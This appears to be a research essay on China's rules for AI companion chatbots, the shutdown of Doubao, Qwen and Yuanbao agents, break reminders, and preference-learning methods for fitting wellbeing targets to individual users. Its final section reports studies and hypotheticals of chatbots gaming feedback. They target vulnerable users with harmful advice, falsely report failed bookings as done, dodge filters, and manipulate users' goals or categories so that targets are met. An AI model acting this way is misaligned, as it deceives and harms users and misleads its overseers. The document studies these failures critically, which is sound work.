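The Measures don't define "continuous", which could matter more than the two-hour threshold. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, told Sixth Tone that she had chatted with a Doubao character for more than five hours a day, including on the way to cafés and when walking home from her lab. If no single conversation lasted two hours, she would never have seen a reminder. Probably nobody in the ChatGPT trial would have seen one either, since even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

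### The dropped ban on imitating older users' relatives

The draft would have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with specified relationships to them, but Article 15 of the final Measures has no such ban. It requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently, respond promptly to questions and requests for help, and protect users' legal rights. An 80-year-old widow may therefore talk to a chatbot that imitates her late husband. Article 14 still bars virtual relatives and partners for minors.

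The dropped ban would have decided who could have such a companion by age alone. It would have treated a lucid widow who enjoys ten minutes a day with an imitation of her husband the same as a man with dementia who waits up for his dead wife to come home. The man might well have been safer under the draft, since he may not understand a warning. The ban appeared in the same article as duties to protect older people's lives and property, so the drafters may have been thinking of fraud.

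Neither version of the rules explains the change. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the final approach as a mix of encouragement and restraint. Article 6 encourages support for special groups and companionship for older people, and a ban on imitating relatives would have limited that companionship. That can't fully explain the change, because the draft also encouraged companionship for older people.

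Regulators may instead have decided to handle imitations of real people in separate rules, though this explanation, like the first, is a guess. Duan and colleagues describe a separate draft on digital humans, open for comment until May 6, which covers the use of people's faces and voices and the interests of the dead.

The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the Measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and propose adding mental condition. This could distinguish the widow from the man with dementia, but it would also require companies to collect or infer sensitive information about their users' minds. A company that found this too risky could stop offering companions.

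### The case for the rules

Chinese newspapers have presented the Measures largely as a way to protect children. People's Daily Overseas Edition describes a boy who began chatting with AI before he started school. He talked late into the night, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable. The article also cites a survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces and cities, in which nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them.

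A hospital in Wenzhou surveyed more than 40,000 pupils and found that about 13% had problems in daily life because of excessive AI use, according to the commentary *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (Dong, 2026). Dong also cites another survey, in which more than a fifth of pupils said that when they were troubled they wanted to talk only to AI.

These figures are a good reason to pay attention to children, but we can infer little from them about a 70-year-old who lives alone. The 13% also refers to AI use in general, which could include a pupil who has ChatGPT do all their homework. Even so, the reminder and the ban on inducing dependence cover users of every age.

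*从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, a 2026 commentary in Legal Daily, argues that regulators have to look at how a companion chatbot works and what it is for, an argument that applies to adults too. Earlier Chinese rules dealt with individual pieces of content, which a company can label, block or delete. But a companion could send thousands of messages that are each acceptable and together manipulate someone's emotions.

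*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes two experts who also link the rules to harm seen in the United States. AI governance expert Yolanda Ma mentions suicides by young people who had used companions, and law professor Angela Zhang points to psychological risks. The Measures leave adults free to have virtual partners, so their text gives little support to some Chinese users' suspicion that the government wants women to give up such partners and have children.

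### What the law required and what companies chose

Yuanbao removed its custom characters, which Chinese companies call agents, on June 30. Doubao and Qwen followed on July 15, the day the Measures took effect. According to *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (Zhen, 2026), Doubao's notice gave "product adjustment" as the only reason. The Measures didn't require the removals but very likely prompted them, given the timing.

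| | What the Measures require | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for adults | Safeguards such as notices and emergency contacts | All three removed custom agents |
| Imitations of dead relatives | A ban for minors | Removed them for adults too, with the other custom agents |
| Task-based agents | Nothing, if they involve no continuing emotional interaction | Removed these as well |
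| Ending a service | Advance notice, with no minimum length | Doubao and Qwen gave less than two weeks |
| Past conversations | An option to copy or delete them | Doubao kept them for three months, Qwen until the closure |

Other companies kept their companions running. People's Daily Overseas Edition found that the apps EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. ByteDance closed the feature in Doubao but kept custom companions in a separate app, Maoxiang, and directed Doubao's users there, so it apparently thought it could offer companions legally.

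In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), computer scientist Sang Jitao links the closures to agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person. But removing memory to reduce attachment also makes it harder for a chatbot to consider a user's circumstances.

### Why close a feature for everyone

The fines are too small to explain the closures by themselves. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that commits a serious violation, or refuses to correct a lesser one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). Fines can reach 200,000 yuan for violations that harm someone's life or health.

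Authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service, which could be far more expensive. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June. ByteDance may have moved companions to Maoxiang to keep a problem with one character from affecting the main app, though it hasn't said so.

The cost of complying probably mattered too. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) warned in February that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作"一刀切"* (Lü, 2026) reported that officials had promised different levels of supervision for different services but hadn't yet published the standards. Analysts told Lü that the big apps had too many user-made agents to review them all.

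Doubao alone had more than 8 million agents in May 2024. Reviewing each for one minute would take one person about 133,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work. Software could do much of this faster, but even a perfect review of an agent wouldn't show whether it was helping the person who used it.

There may also have been a commercial reason. Bao (2026), in *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能*, describes role-play agents as expensive to run and hard to earn money from. A company's yearly profit from keeping them is roughly

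profit = m × N − R − E

where N is the number of users, m is what the company earns from each after running costs, R is the cost of reviewing agents and checking identities, and E is the expected cost of penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million users bring in 3 yuan each and R is 4 million yuan. The company loses 1 million yuan a year even if it never pays a fine. Adding the maximum fine every year would increase the loss to 1.2 million, so the size of the fine hardly affects the decision.

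Users' wellbeing enters this equation only where it affects income or penalties. Working out who benefits would raise R. A company may face an investigation if it keeps the feature and someone is harmed, but the Measures impose no specific penalty if it closes the feature and a lonely user gets worse. They require companies to plan for safety when a service ends and to give advance notice where possible, but not to find out who would be hurt or to help people move their companions elsewhere.

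The simplest way to change this calculation would be to require practical help for users. In the study of 30 disruptions, loneliness rose more when users had no such help. Doubao did better than Qwen because it gave people three months to move their characters to Maoxiang. However, Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers aren't connected, and some users doubted that their companions would be the same after the move.

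### What users lost

Li's character was Scaramouche, from the video game *Genshin Impact*. She began using it to cope with stress at college, and told Sixth Tone that it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood the business and legal reasons for the closure but felt it disregarded users' rights and emotional investment. The Associated Press interviewed Li Linlin, also 24, who may be the same person. She had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him.

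Another Sixth Tone interviewee, surnamed Chen, is closer to the users the rules are meant to protect. In November 2025, she created an agent based on her ex-boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. By July, she and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages, or around 150 a day. The agent let her say things she had kept to herself, but it also made her cling to the past, and she began to value it more than her memories of the real man.

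Chen might have benefited from using companion chatbots less, but closing Doubao's agents didn't straightforwardly reduce her use. She was overwhelmed by grief, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another imitation on a different platform. The replacements didn't feel the same, so she may eventually give up on them. She said she would gladly pay if Doubao reopened the feature.

Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She seems to have used it to compensate for a lack of company, and to have needed it only for a while. She wasn't very attached to AI herself but sympathized with people who were.

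Like the GPT-4o survey, these reports probably drew mostly on people who were upset about a loss, so they can't show whether people like Li outnumber people like Chen. Both reports mention imitations of the dead, but neither quotes a bereaved user.

Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that other people don't recognize this kind of grief. She wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters. This would help both Li and Chen without the company having to decide which of them had been better off with the chatbot.

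### Reminders in New York and California

New York and California set longer intervals between reminders. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The table shows both laws as originally passed.

| | Who gets the reminder | How often | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | To watch the time |
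| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start, then at least every three hours | That they aren't talking to a human |
| California | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | To take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human |

An isolated 80-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours without stopping would get reminders at two and four hours in China, and at the start and three hours in New York. California's law wouldn't require a break reminder for her. Of the three rules, only California's limits timed reminders to minors, the group its drafters were most worried about.

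New York's message could help someone who has forgotten they are talking to an AI, but users who already know this might find it annoying or take it as a reminder that they have nobody else. A message about how long they have been talking is probably less hurtful, although it implies that long conversations are a problem.

### Do reminders work?

Research on phones suggests that prompts can reduce use. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested a system against smartphone overuse that learned when to interrupt each person. In an eight-week study of 71 people, visits to apps fell by about 7–9%. A pop-up that appears every two hours for everyone may reduce use less, because it can't adapt to the person. Fewer visits don't show that anyone felt better, and closing a shopping app is different from leaving a conversation with a companion chatbot.

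Even a weak reminder has one clear advantage over a closure, which is that a mistake costs the user much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman talks to a companion for five hours a day and each hour adds 0.2 points to her wellbeing. If a reminder leads her to stop half an hour earlier, she loses

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points

a day. If the company removes the companion, she loses all five hours, or 1.0 point, and may grieve for it as well. She can also ignore the reminder and lose almost nothing.

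The same arithmetic shows that a reminder's benefit is limited. If she instead loses 0.2 points for each hour she chats, the reminder saves her 0.1 points a day, while stopping completely would save her 1.0. A person as attached as Chen would probably dismiss the pop-up and keep typing. Reminders therefore make most sense when a company doesn't know whether someone benefits, and they are a poor substitute for help when it has good evidence that someone is in trouble.

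Users could also choose the interval themselves. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes an optional setting in its chatbot Claude that shows users a reminder after a daily amount of use they choose. Because the setting tracks use over the whole day, it would count five hours spread over many short chats, which China's rule could miss. Users can always keep chatting after the reminder. The setting suits people who know roughly how much use is good for them, but Chen would have had to turn it on herself at a time when she wanted to keep talking.

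## Targets fitted to each user

A fitted target is a wellbeing target set for one user or a small group, based on their goals, circumstances or measured responses. A simple example is a break reminder whose interval the user chooses. Fitted targets are the obvious solution when an average target suits most people but harms a few. A company can fit a target in at least four ways, which the table applies to an invented user, a retired man of 72 who lives alone and talks to a chatbot for two hours a day.

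| Basis for the target | What the target might be | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|
| His group | A limit chosen for people over 70 who live alone | His age and household |
| His stated goals | Phone his daughter twice a week and be asleep by midnight | What he says he wants |
| His measured response | The amount of use that goes with his best days | His daily ratings at different amounts of use |
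| What he would endorse on reflection | Use he would still approve of after thinking it over | His considered judgment, or a good prediction of it |

Fitting targets to groups takes the least effort, and OpenAI already does it for users under 18. But a group target is still set for the average member of a smaller population. ElliQ's older users include both a shut-in with little other company and a woman who skipped bingo to talk to the robot. Knowing a user's group may also do little to change a chatbot's advice. GPT-5 and Claude barely reduced their advice to mask when Gupta and Buryi told them only that a user was neurodivergent.

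When users state their goals, they can mention things no usage log would show, such as a daughter waiting for a call. But people also state goals they think they ought to have. An autistic woman whose colleagues keep inviting her out might ask for help socializing more when she needs a quiet weekend. Goals can also change, and a widow's may be out of date within months.

### What a person would endorse on reflection

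*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to have, applies the reflection standard to reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. The case is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

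This standard has advantages over a time limit. It allows a disabled man to talk to a chatbot for four hours a day if he has thought about it and is glad of the company, and it can rule out twenty minutes for someone who wants to stop.

Askell and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of training any uniform rule into a model. If Anthropic taught Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. A rule about mentioning friends could presumably generalize in the same way.

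The difficulty is the word "would". The user usually hasn't done the reflecting, so the model has to predict the result. Some of the people in earlier sections show how hard that is:

- Chen said that the imitation of her ex-boyfriend made her cling to the past, and also that she would gladly pay to have it back. Both sound like considered judgments.
- A woman with advanced dementia can't reflect on her use of ElliQ, so someone would have to guess what she would have thought at 70.
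- A man whose delusion a chatbot encourages may endorse his use sincerely and at length. The standard protects him only if "on reflection" means reflection with accurate beliefs.
- The man who can't get into his friends' pub may endorse four hours a day given the options he has, but not if the pub had a ramp.

A company can avoid some of the guesswork by asking users. It could show the 72-year-old a summary of his past week and ask whether he is glad he spent it that way, then ask about the same week three months later. If he says yes both times, that is decent evidence that he endorses how he spent the time. Someone other than the chatbot should ask, because people may not want to disappoint it.

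### Why ordinary preference training overlooks small groups

Once a company has chosen a target, it has to train the model towards it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r to use in training. The standard formula for the chance that someone chooses answer a over answer b is

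P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Nothing in this formula depends on who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the person choosing is lonely. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

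BC(a) = the average, over all answers b, of the share of people who prefer a to b

One example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. This spares most users a little boredom, but a poorer student may miss information they needed to afford college.

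The problem is that a vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. In the invented example from the first section, an hour less per day gave typical users 0.2 points of wellbeing and cost atypical users 1.0. Suppose that each user picks whichever of two answers is better for them, and only one of the answers encourages less use. If 20% of users are atypical, following that advice changes average wellbeing by

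0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.04

so a company that measured wellbeing would drop the advice. But 80% of users still vote for it, and preference training keeps it. The average turns against the advice once atypical users exceed one in six, while the vote turns only once they exceed one in two. Ordinary preference training can therefore be harsher on atypical users than an average target is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. Instead, they propose giving each answer a range of possible scores, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation that the answers explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53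 for the two combined, which revealed the hidden split. On prompts designed to trick it, the reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%.

A developer could use this method to discover that the advice "try to get out more" divides users, but not which users it hurts. A chatbot trained to avoid divisive answers would also withhold the advice from a student who has stopped seeing friends.

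### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for whichever group the model currently serves worst. Their objective is

maximize over π: [min over groups u of F_u(π)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot in training and F_u(π) is the average reward that group u gets from its answers. The KL term measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

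An algorithm can sort users into groups without the developer knowing who belongs to which. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

The researchers first showed how poorly a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes. The table gives the share of each group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

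| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 : 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 : 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 : 1 | 72% | 42% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the result was slightly worse than chance even for a minority of one in three. With the same two groups at a ratio of 10 to 1, a chatbot trained with a single reward model beat the original model in only 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. MaxMin training raised that to 60% without worsening results for the majority.

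The algorithm sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had told it to look for two groups, and the groups were equal in size. Finding an unknown group that makes up 5% of users is much harder. MaxMin training also produces one chatbot for everybody, so it works best when one answer can please every group. In another test, 80% of users wanted cheerful movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a short, cheerful review satisfied both. A single answer can't suit both a user who needs a push to go out tonight and one who needs to be left alone.

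Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a chatbot give different groups different answers. The groups can overlap, so an autistic widower can belong to two. For every group named in advance, they guarantee that no fixed mix of answers would beat the chatbot's answers by much in that group's comparisons. They measure the result with a version of distortion, a concept from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which divides the welfare a group would get from its best fixed mix of answers by the welfare it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups.

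This guarantee has two drawbacks for small groups. The error for a group depends on how many of its members give feedback. The company needs about 50 times as many users in total to learn about a group that makes up 1% of users as precisely as one that makes up half. It also has to know who belongs to each group, both during training and every time someone uses the chatbot.

### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

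A company can also infer what kind of user someone is from their choices, without asking about age or disability. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarize each user as a short list of numbers, z. One part of their system, the encoder q, estimates z from a few of the user's earlier choices, and the reward model then scores answers for that z. Training maximizes

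E[log P(user's choice | answers, z)] − β × KL(q(z | earlier choices) ‖ p(z))

The log-probability is higher when z predicts the user's choices well. The KL penalty pulls each user's z towards p(z), a fixed distribution shared by all users, so the system needs evidence before it treats someone as unusual.

With two simulated types of user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, this method correctly predicted 75% of disputed choices, compared with 50% for ordinary preference training. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers compare the information the method needs to a survey of two to eight questions.

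Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that this approach can fail on more complex data because the encoder may give every user nearly the same z. The system then reverts to a single reward model that ignores minority preferences, while the company still believes it is personalizing. They reduced the problem by creating an opposite for each user, with all of that user's choices reversed, and training the encoder to place the two on opposite sides.

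Pooling data across users also protects unusual users only partly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalization methods. In one dataset, a simulated user agreed with the majority just 33% of the time. A separate reward model for each user preserved that user's preferences, while a method that also learned from everyone else preserved them only partly. But fitting models to individuals reduced scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

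Real people have been harder to fit than simulated ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

They fitted this to 200 people who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part δ_u changed prediction accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users who had made only five comparisons, fitting a personal part made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than treating those users as average.

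The method easily found strong differences that the researchers had added to artificial data, so the real differences were probably small or took a form it couldn't detect. The data weren't collected to study companionship, so they don't show that lonely and well-connected users need the same answers. But they do give good reason to doubt a company that promises a personal wellbeing target after a five-question quiz.

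All of these methods learn which answers people prefer, but people can prefer answers that don't help them, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. So to fit a target to a user's wellbeing, a company has to measure that wellbeing.

### How slowly one person's response can be learned

Suppose the 72-year-old agrees to an experiment. On some days he uses the chatbot for two hours and on others for half an hour, and every evening he rates his day. His ratings vary with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and each day is independent of the last. The true difference between the two conditions (δ) is 0.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of days he needs in each condition is

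n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 0.04 = 392

The whole experiment would take 784 days, or more than two years. Real moods also carry over from one day to the next. If his ratings had a day-to-day correlation of 0.3 and he spent long blocks of time in each condition, he would need about 730 days in each condition.

The answer might be out of date by then, since the effects of social media on the adolescents Pouwels and colleagues studied seemed to change within six months.

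Large effects are much easier to find. Detecting an effect of 0.8 points would take about 25 days in each condition, or seven weeks in total. An experiment like this could identify the people who would lose most from a target set for the average user, if they were willing to give up most of their chatbot time on half of those days.

### How pooling pulls an unusual person towards the average

A company that can't wait that long can combine a user's own data with what it knows about everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heavy use (two hours a day) has a mean effect of m = −0.2 points across users, compared with half an hour, and that the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of τ = 0.3. If a user's own data show an effect of d after n days in each condition, the pooled estimate is

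estimate = m + w × (d − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/n)

The weight w is the share of trust the company places in the user's own data. Now take a woman for whom the true effect of heavy use is +0.8. After 14 days split evenly between the conditions, n is 7 and

w = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.286) = 0.24

expected estimate = −0.2 + 0.24 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.04

The chatbot helps her a great deal, but the company would expect to find almost no effect. After 60 days, w rises to 0.57 and the expected estimate rises to 0.37, which is still less than half the true effect.

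Companies pool data because it makes them right more often about most people. The table shows how often the estimate would have the wrong sign after 14 days.

| | Own data only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user (true effect −0.2) | 35% | 6% |
| Unusual user (true effect +0.8) | 7% | 38% |

Pooling keeps many typical users from being wrongly told that heavy use is good for them, but it also means that more than a third of users like this woman would be told to cut down on something that helps them. After 60 days, that share falls below 1%.

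Part of the problem is the assumption that effects follow a bell curve, which implies that only about one person in 2,300 would benefit as much as she does. If users instead come in two types, as in the first section (95% with an effect of −0.2 and 5% with +1.0), a company could estimate the chance that someone belongs to the rarer type. If a user's data showed an effect of 1.0, that chance would be about 40% after 14 days of data and above 99% after 60. This is a good argument for methods that look for types of user, as long as the types are real.

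An expected effect of 0.04 after two weeks is a weak estimate. It gives the company a reason to keep measuring or to leave her alone, but not to limit her use.

### The cost of classifying people

Most of these methods require a company to sort people into categories such as disabled, lonely or bereaved. The 72-year-old may not mind telling a chatbot that he eats alone on weekdays, but he may strongly object to a company storing the word "lonely" next to his name, where an advertiser, a hacker or a relative who shares his account might see it. Dong and colleagues warn that personalized models need strong privacy safeguards to prevent misuse of such data.

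Inferring a user's type from their choices avoids an awkward question, but it can be more intrusive than asking, because a user who doesn't know a guess is being made can't decline to answer or correct it. Most guesses that a user belongs to a rare group could also be wrong, as with the detector for emotional reliance. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution seems reasonable for disability and bereavement.

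Some researchers have developed ways to personalize models without collecting everyone's choices in one place. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the method of inferring a user's type to this setting. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) train a shared model while giving more weight to groups it has served badly, which improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with simple averaging. Such methods leave less for a hacker to steal from a central database, but a man who notices that his chatbot has started speaking to him more gently may still feel humiliated, wherever the label is stored.

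A company can reduce this harm by recording what a user needs instead of a label such as "autistic". The instruction "Don't suggest group activities" is just as useful to a chatbot and reveals less about the user. It is also more accurate, because many autistic people like group activities. The user can read, understand and delete it.

Consent should also be specific. A widow who tells a chatbot that her husband has died has agreed to talk about him, but not to join a group of bereaved users whose responses the company studies. The company may want more feedback from her than from other users, because learning about a small group requires feedback from a larger share of its members. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited feedback budget among different kinds of user. If a company gives small groups more of that budget to serve them better, it will also question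 their members more than other users, though they may have less energy to answer.

### Letting users set or refuse a target

The simplest way to avoid classifying users is to let them set their own target, accept one the company suggests, or refuse to have one. This takes little effort and works from the first day. It also respects what Askell and colleagues describe as the user's right to decide matters within their own life.

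Anthropic calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one", and wants Claude to be more careful with requests to loosen its defaults than with requests to tighten them. Claude would immediately agree to remind a user to see friends, but might hesitate if asked to stop mentioning friends. This caution makes sense when wrongly loosening a default does more harm than wrongly tightening it, as it could for someone who is dropping their friends. But it disadvantages atypical users who need a default loosened, such as a housebound person with no friends nearby. Businesses that build products on Claude can also prevent users from changing its behavior, so whether a user can opt out may depend on which app they use.

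The main argument against letting people refuse targets is that those most harmed by heavy use may be the first to refuse them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI needs a non-negotiable minimum standard, even though this would override many of people's actual preferences. A narrow version would work here. Adults could refuse any target for minutes of use, attachment or socializing, but they couldn't switch off the chatbot's response to signs of suicide risk or psychosis.

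A refusal could also expire after three months, when the company would show the user how their use had changed and ask again. Chen created her imitation in November 2025, so she would have been asked again in February and May, before Doubao closed the feature in July.

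## How fitted targets can be gamed

To fit a target to someone, a company has to give its chatbot information about that person, and training can teach the chatbot to use that information in ways the company didn't intend. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users and fairly small models.

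The researchers wrote scenarios in which a harmful answer could earn better feedback than a helpful one. In one, a user tells a therapy chatbot that they are tempted to take drugs or steal. In another, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails with an error the user can't see. Others involved questions about politics and advice on risky choices. A language model played the users and supplied the feedback, which stood in for a thumbs up or thumbs down.

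The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected its conversations, marked those with especially good or bad feedback, and trained it to answer more like the good ones. They repeated this until the feedback stopped improving. When all users gave feedback that could reward harm, the chatbot began giving harmful answers within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and the booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through.

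The researchers then repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users easy to influence. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. They gave good feedback when the chatbot supported a harmful plan. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans in this small group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe anyone as gullible, so it must have picked up other cues.

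The training rewarded this difference in treatment. A chatbot that encouraged every user would get bad feedback from the 98%, and one that encouraged nobody would miss easy approval from the 2%, so the highest score goes only to a chatbot that distinguishes between the two groups. Fitted targets also require a chatbot to distinguish between users.

### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior. But they improved its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, which made the harm harder to notice. When only 2% of users were easy to influence, the trained chatbot scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

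Filtering worked somewhat better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it flagged as harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario it also led the chatbot to switch from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. If a company asked such a model why it had relaxed someone's target, the explanation would probably appeal to the user's wellbeing too.

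This early result has clear limits. There were no real users, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew five months later suggests that real products can also drift towards seeking users' approval, although it flattered users in general and didn't single out vulnerable users.

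The experiment also rewarded approval, while a fitted target is supposed to reward wellbeing. But the two rewards are similar when the target depends on users' reports about their own lives. A chatbot or its maker could game such a target in at least five ways.

### Moving a user into an easier category

Suppose a company sets a target of at most one hour a day for users with family nearby and three hours for users who rarely see anyone. The 72-year-old from the last section chats for two hours a day, and his daughter visits on Sundays. One week he mentions that she is away, and the chatbot saves a note that he has no regular visitors. The note moves him into the second category, so he now meets his target, although his use and his life haven't changed.

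Fitted targets can be gamed without anyone intending it. If the company rewards the model for meeting targets, and the model's own notes help decide users' categories, training will favor notes that lead to easier targets.

Health insurance provides good evidence that categories drift when money depends on them. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. Otherwise, insurers would do best by attracting only healthy people. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2015) estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. This difference may not all be fraud, because insurers can also look harder for illnesses that people really have.

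According to the University of Texas's account of the study, *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually* (UT News, 2015), the excess payments could total about $640 per member, or almost $10.5 billion, a year. The regulator began reducing all reported scores in 2010, and by 2014 this had cut the excess to about $120 per member, or $2 billion.

A uniform reduction can't fix the problem, because insurers inflate their scores by different amounts. If the regulator cuts every score by 6%, an insurer that inflates by 16% still gains substantially, while an honest one loses money and has a reason to start inflating. A regulator that assumed all chatbot companies exaggerated their users' isolation would give honest companies the same incentive.

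### Shaping the goals a user states

The 72-year-old has set a goal of phoning his daughter twice a week. After he misses a call and says he feels guilty, the chatbot tells him that close families don't need a schedule and suggests changing the goal to "stay in touch when it feels right." He agrees and feels better. He now meets his goal every week, but he speaks to his daughter about once a month.

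Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze this problem mathematically. They let a person's evaluation of an action depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the AI can influence. One obvious objective is to score each action a_t by what the person thinks at the time:

U = R(θ_0, a_0) + R(θ_1, a_1) + R(θ_2, a_2) + …

In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first time, Bob still dislikes such content, and the system loses 100 points. After that he likes it, and the system gains 100 points each time. Over ten steps the total is

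−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

so the best strategy is to change Bob, even though he didn't want it at the start.

Carroll and colleagues show that even when everything is scored by the person's initial state of mind, θ_0, an AI can still gain by influencing them in ways they come to hate. It can also lock in whatever they wanted on the first day. In one example, Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may then keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself. A widow who set her goals two weeks after her husband's death could have the same problem.

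Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All eight either risk unwanted influence or are so restrictive that they often allow only inaction. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

The result weakens the case for asking what a user would endorse on reflection. If the company shows the 72-year-old a record of his month and asks whether he is happy with it, he will sincerely say yes, because the chatbot has influenced the preferences he uses to judge it. It also isn't obvious that the chatbot did wrong, since the same advice could be good for someone whose daughter found the calls a burden.

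### Lowering the starting point

A target based on improvement compares an earlier measurement with a later one, and a worse earlier result raises the score as much as a better later one. For example, a company could send new users frequent notifications for two weeks, record their average use, and then stop the notifications. Use would fall, and the company could report that it had helped people cut down.

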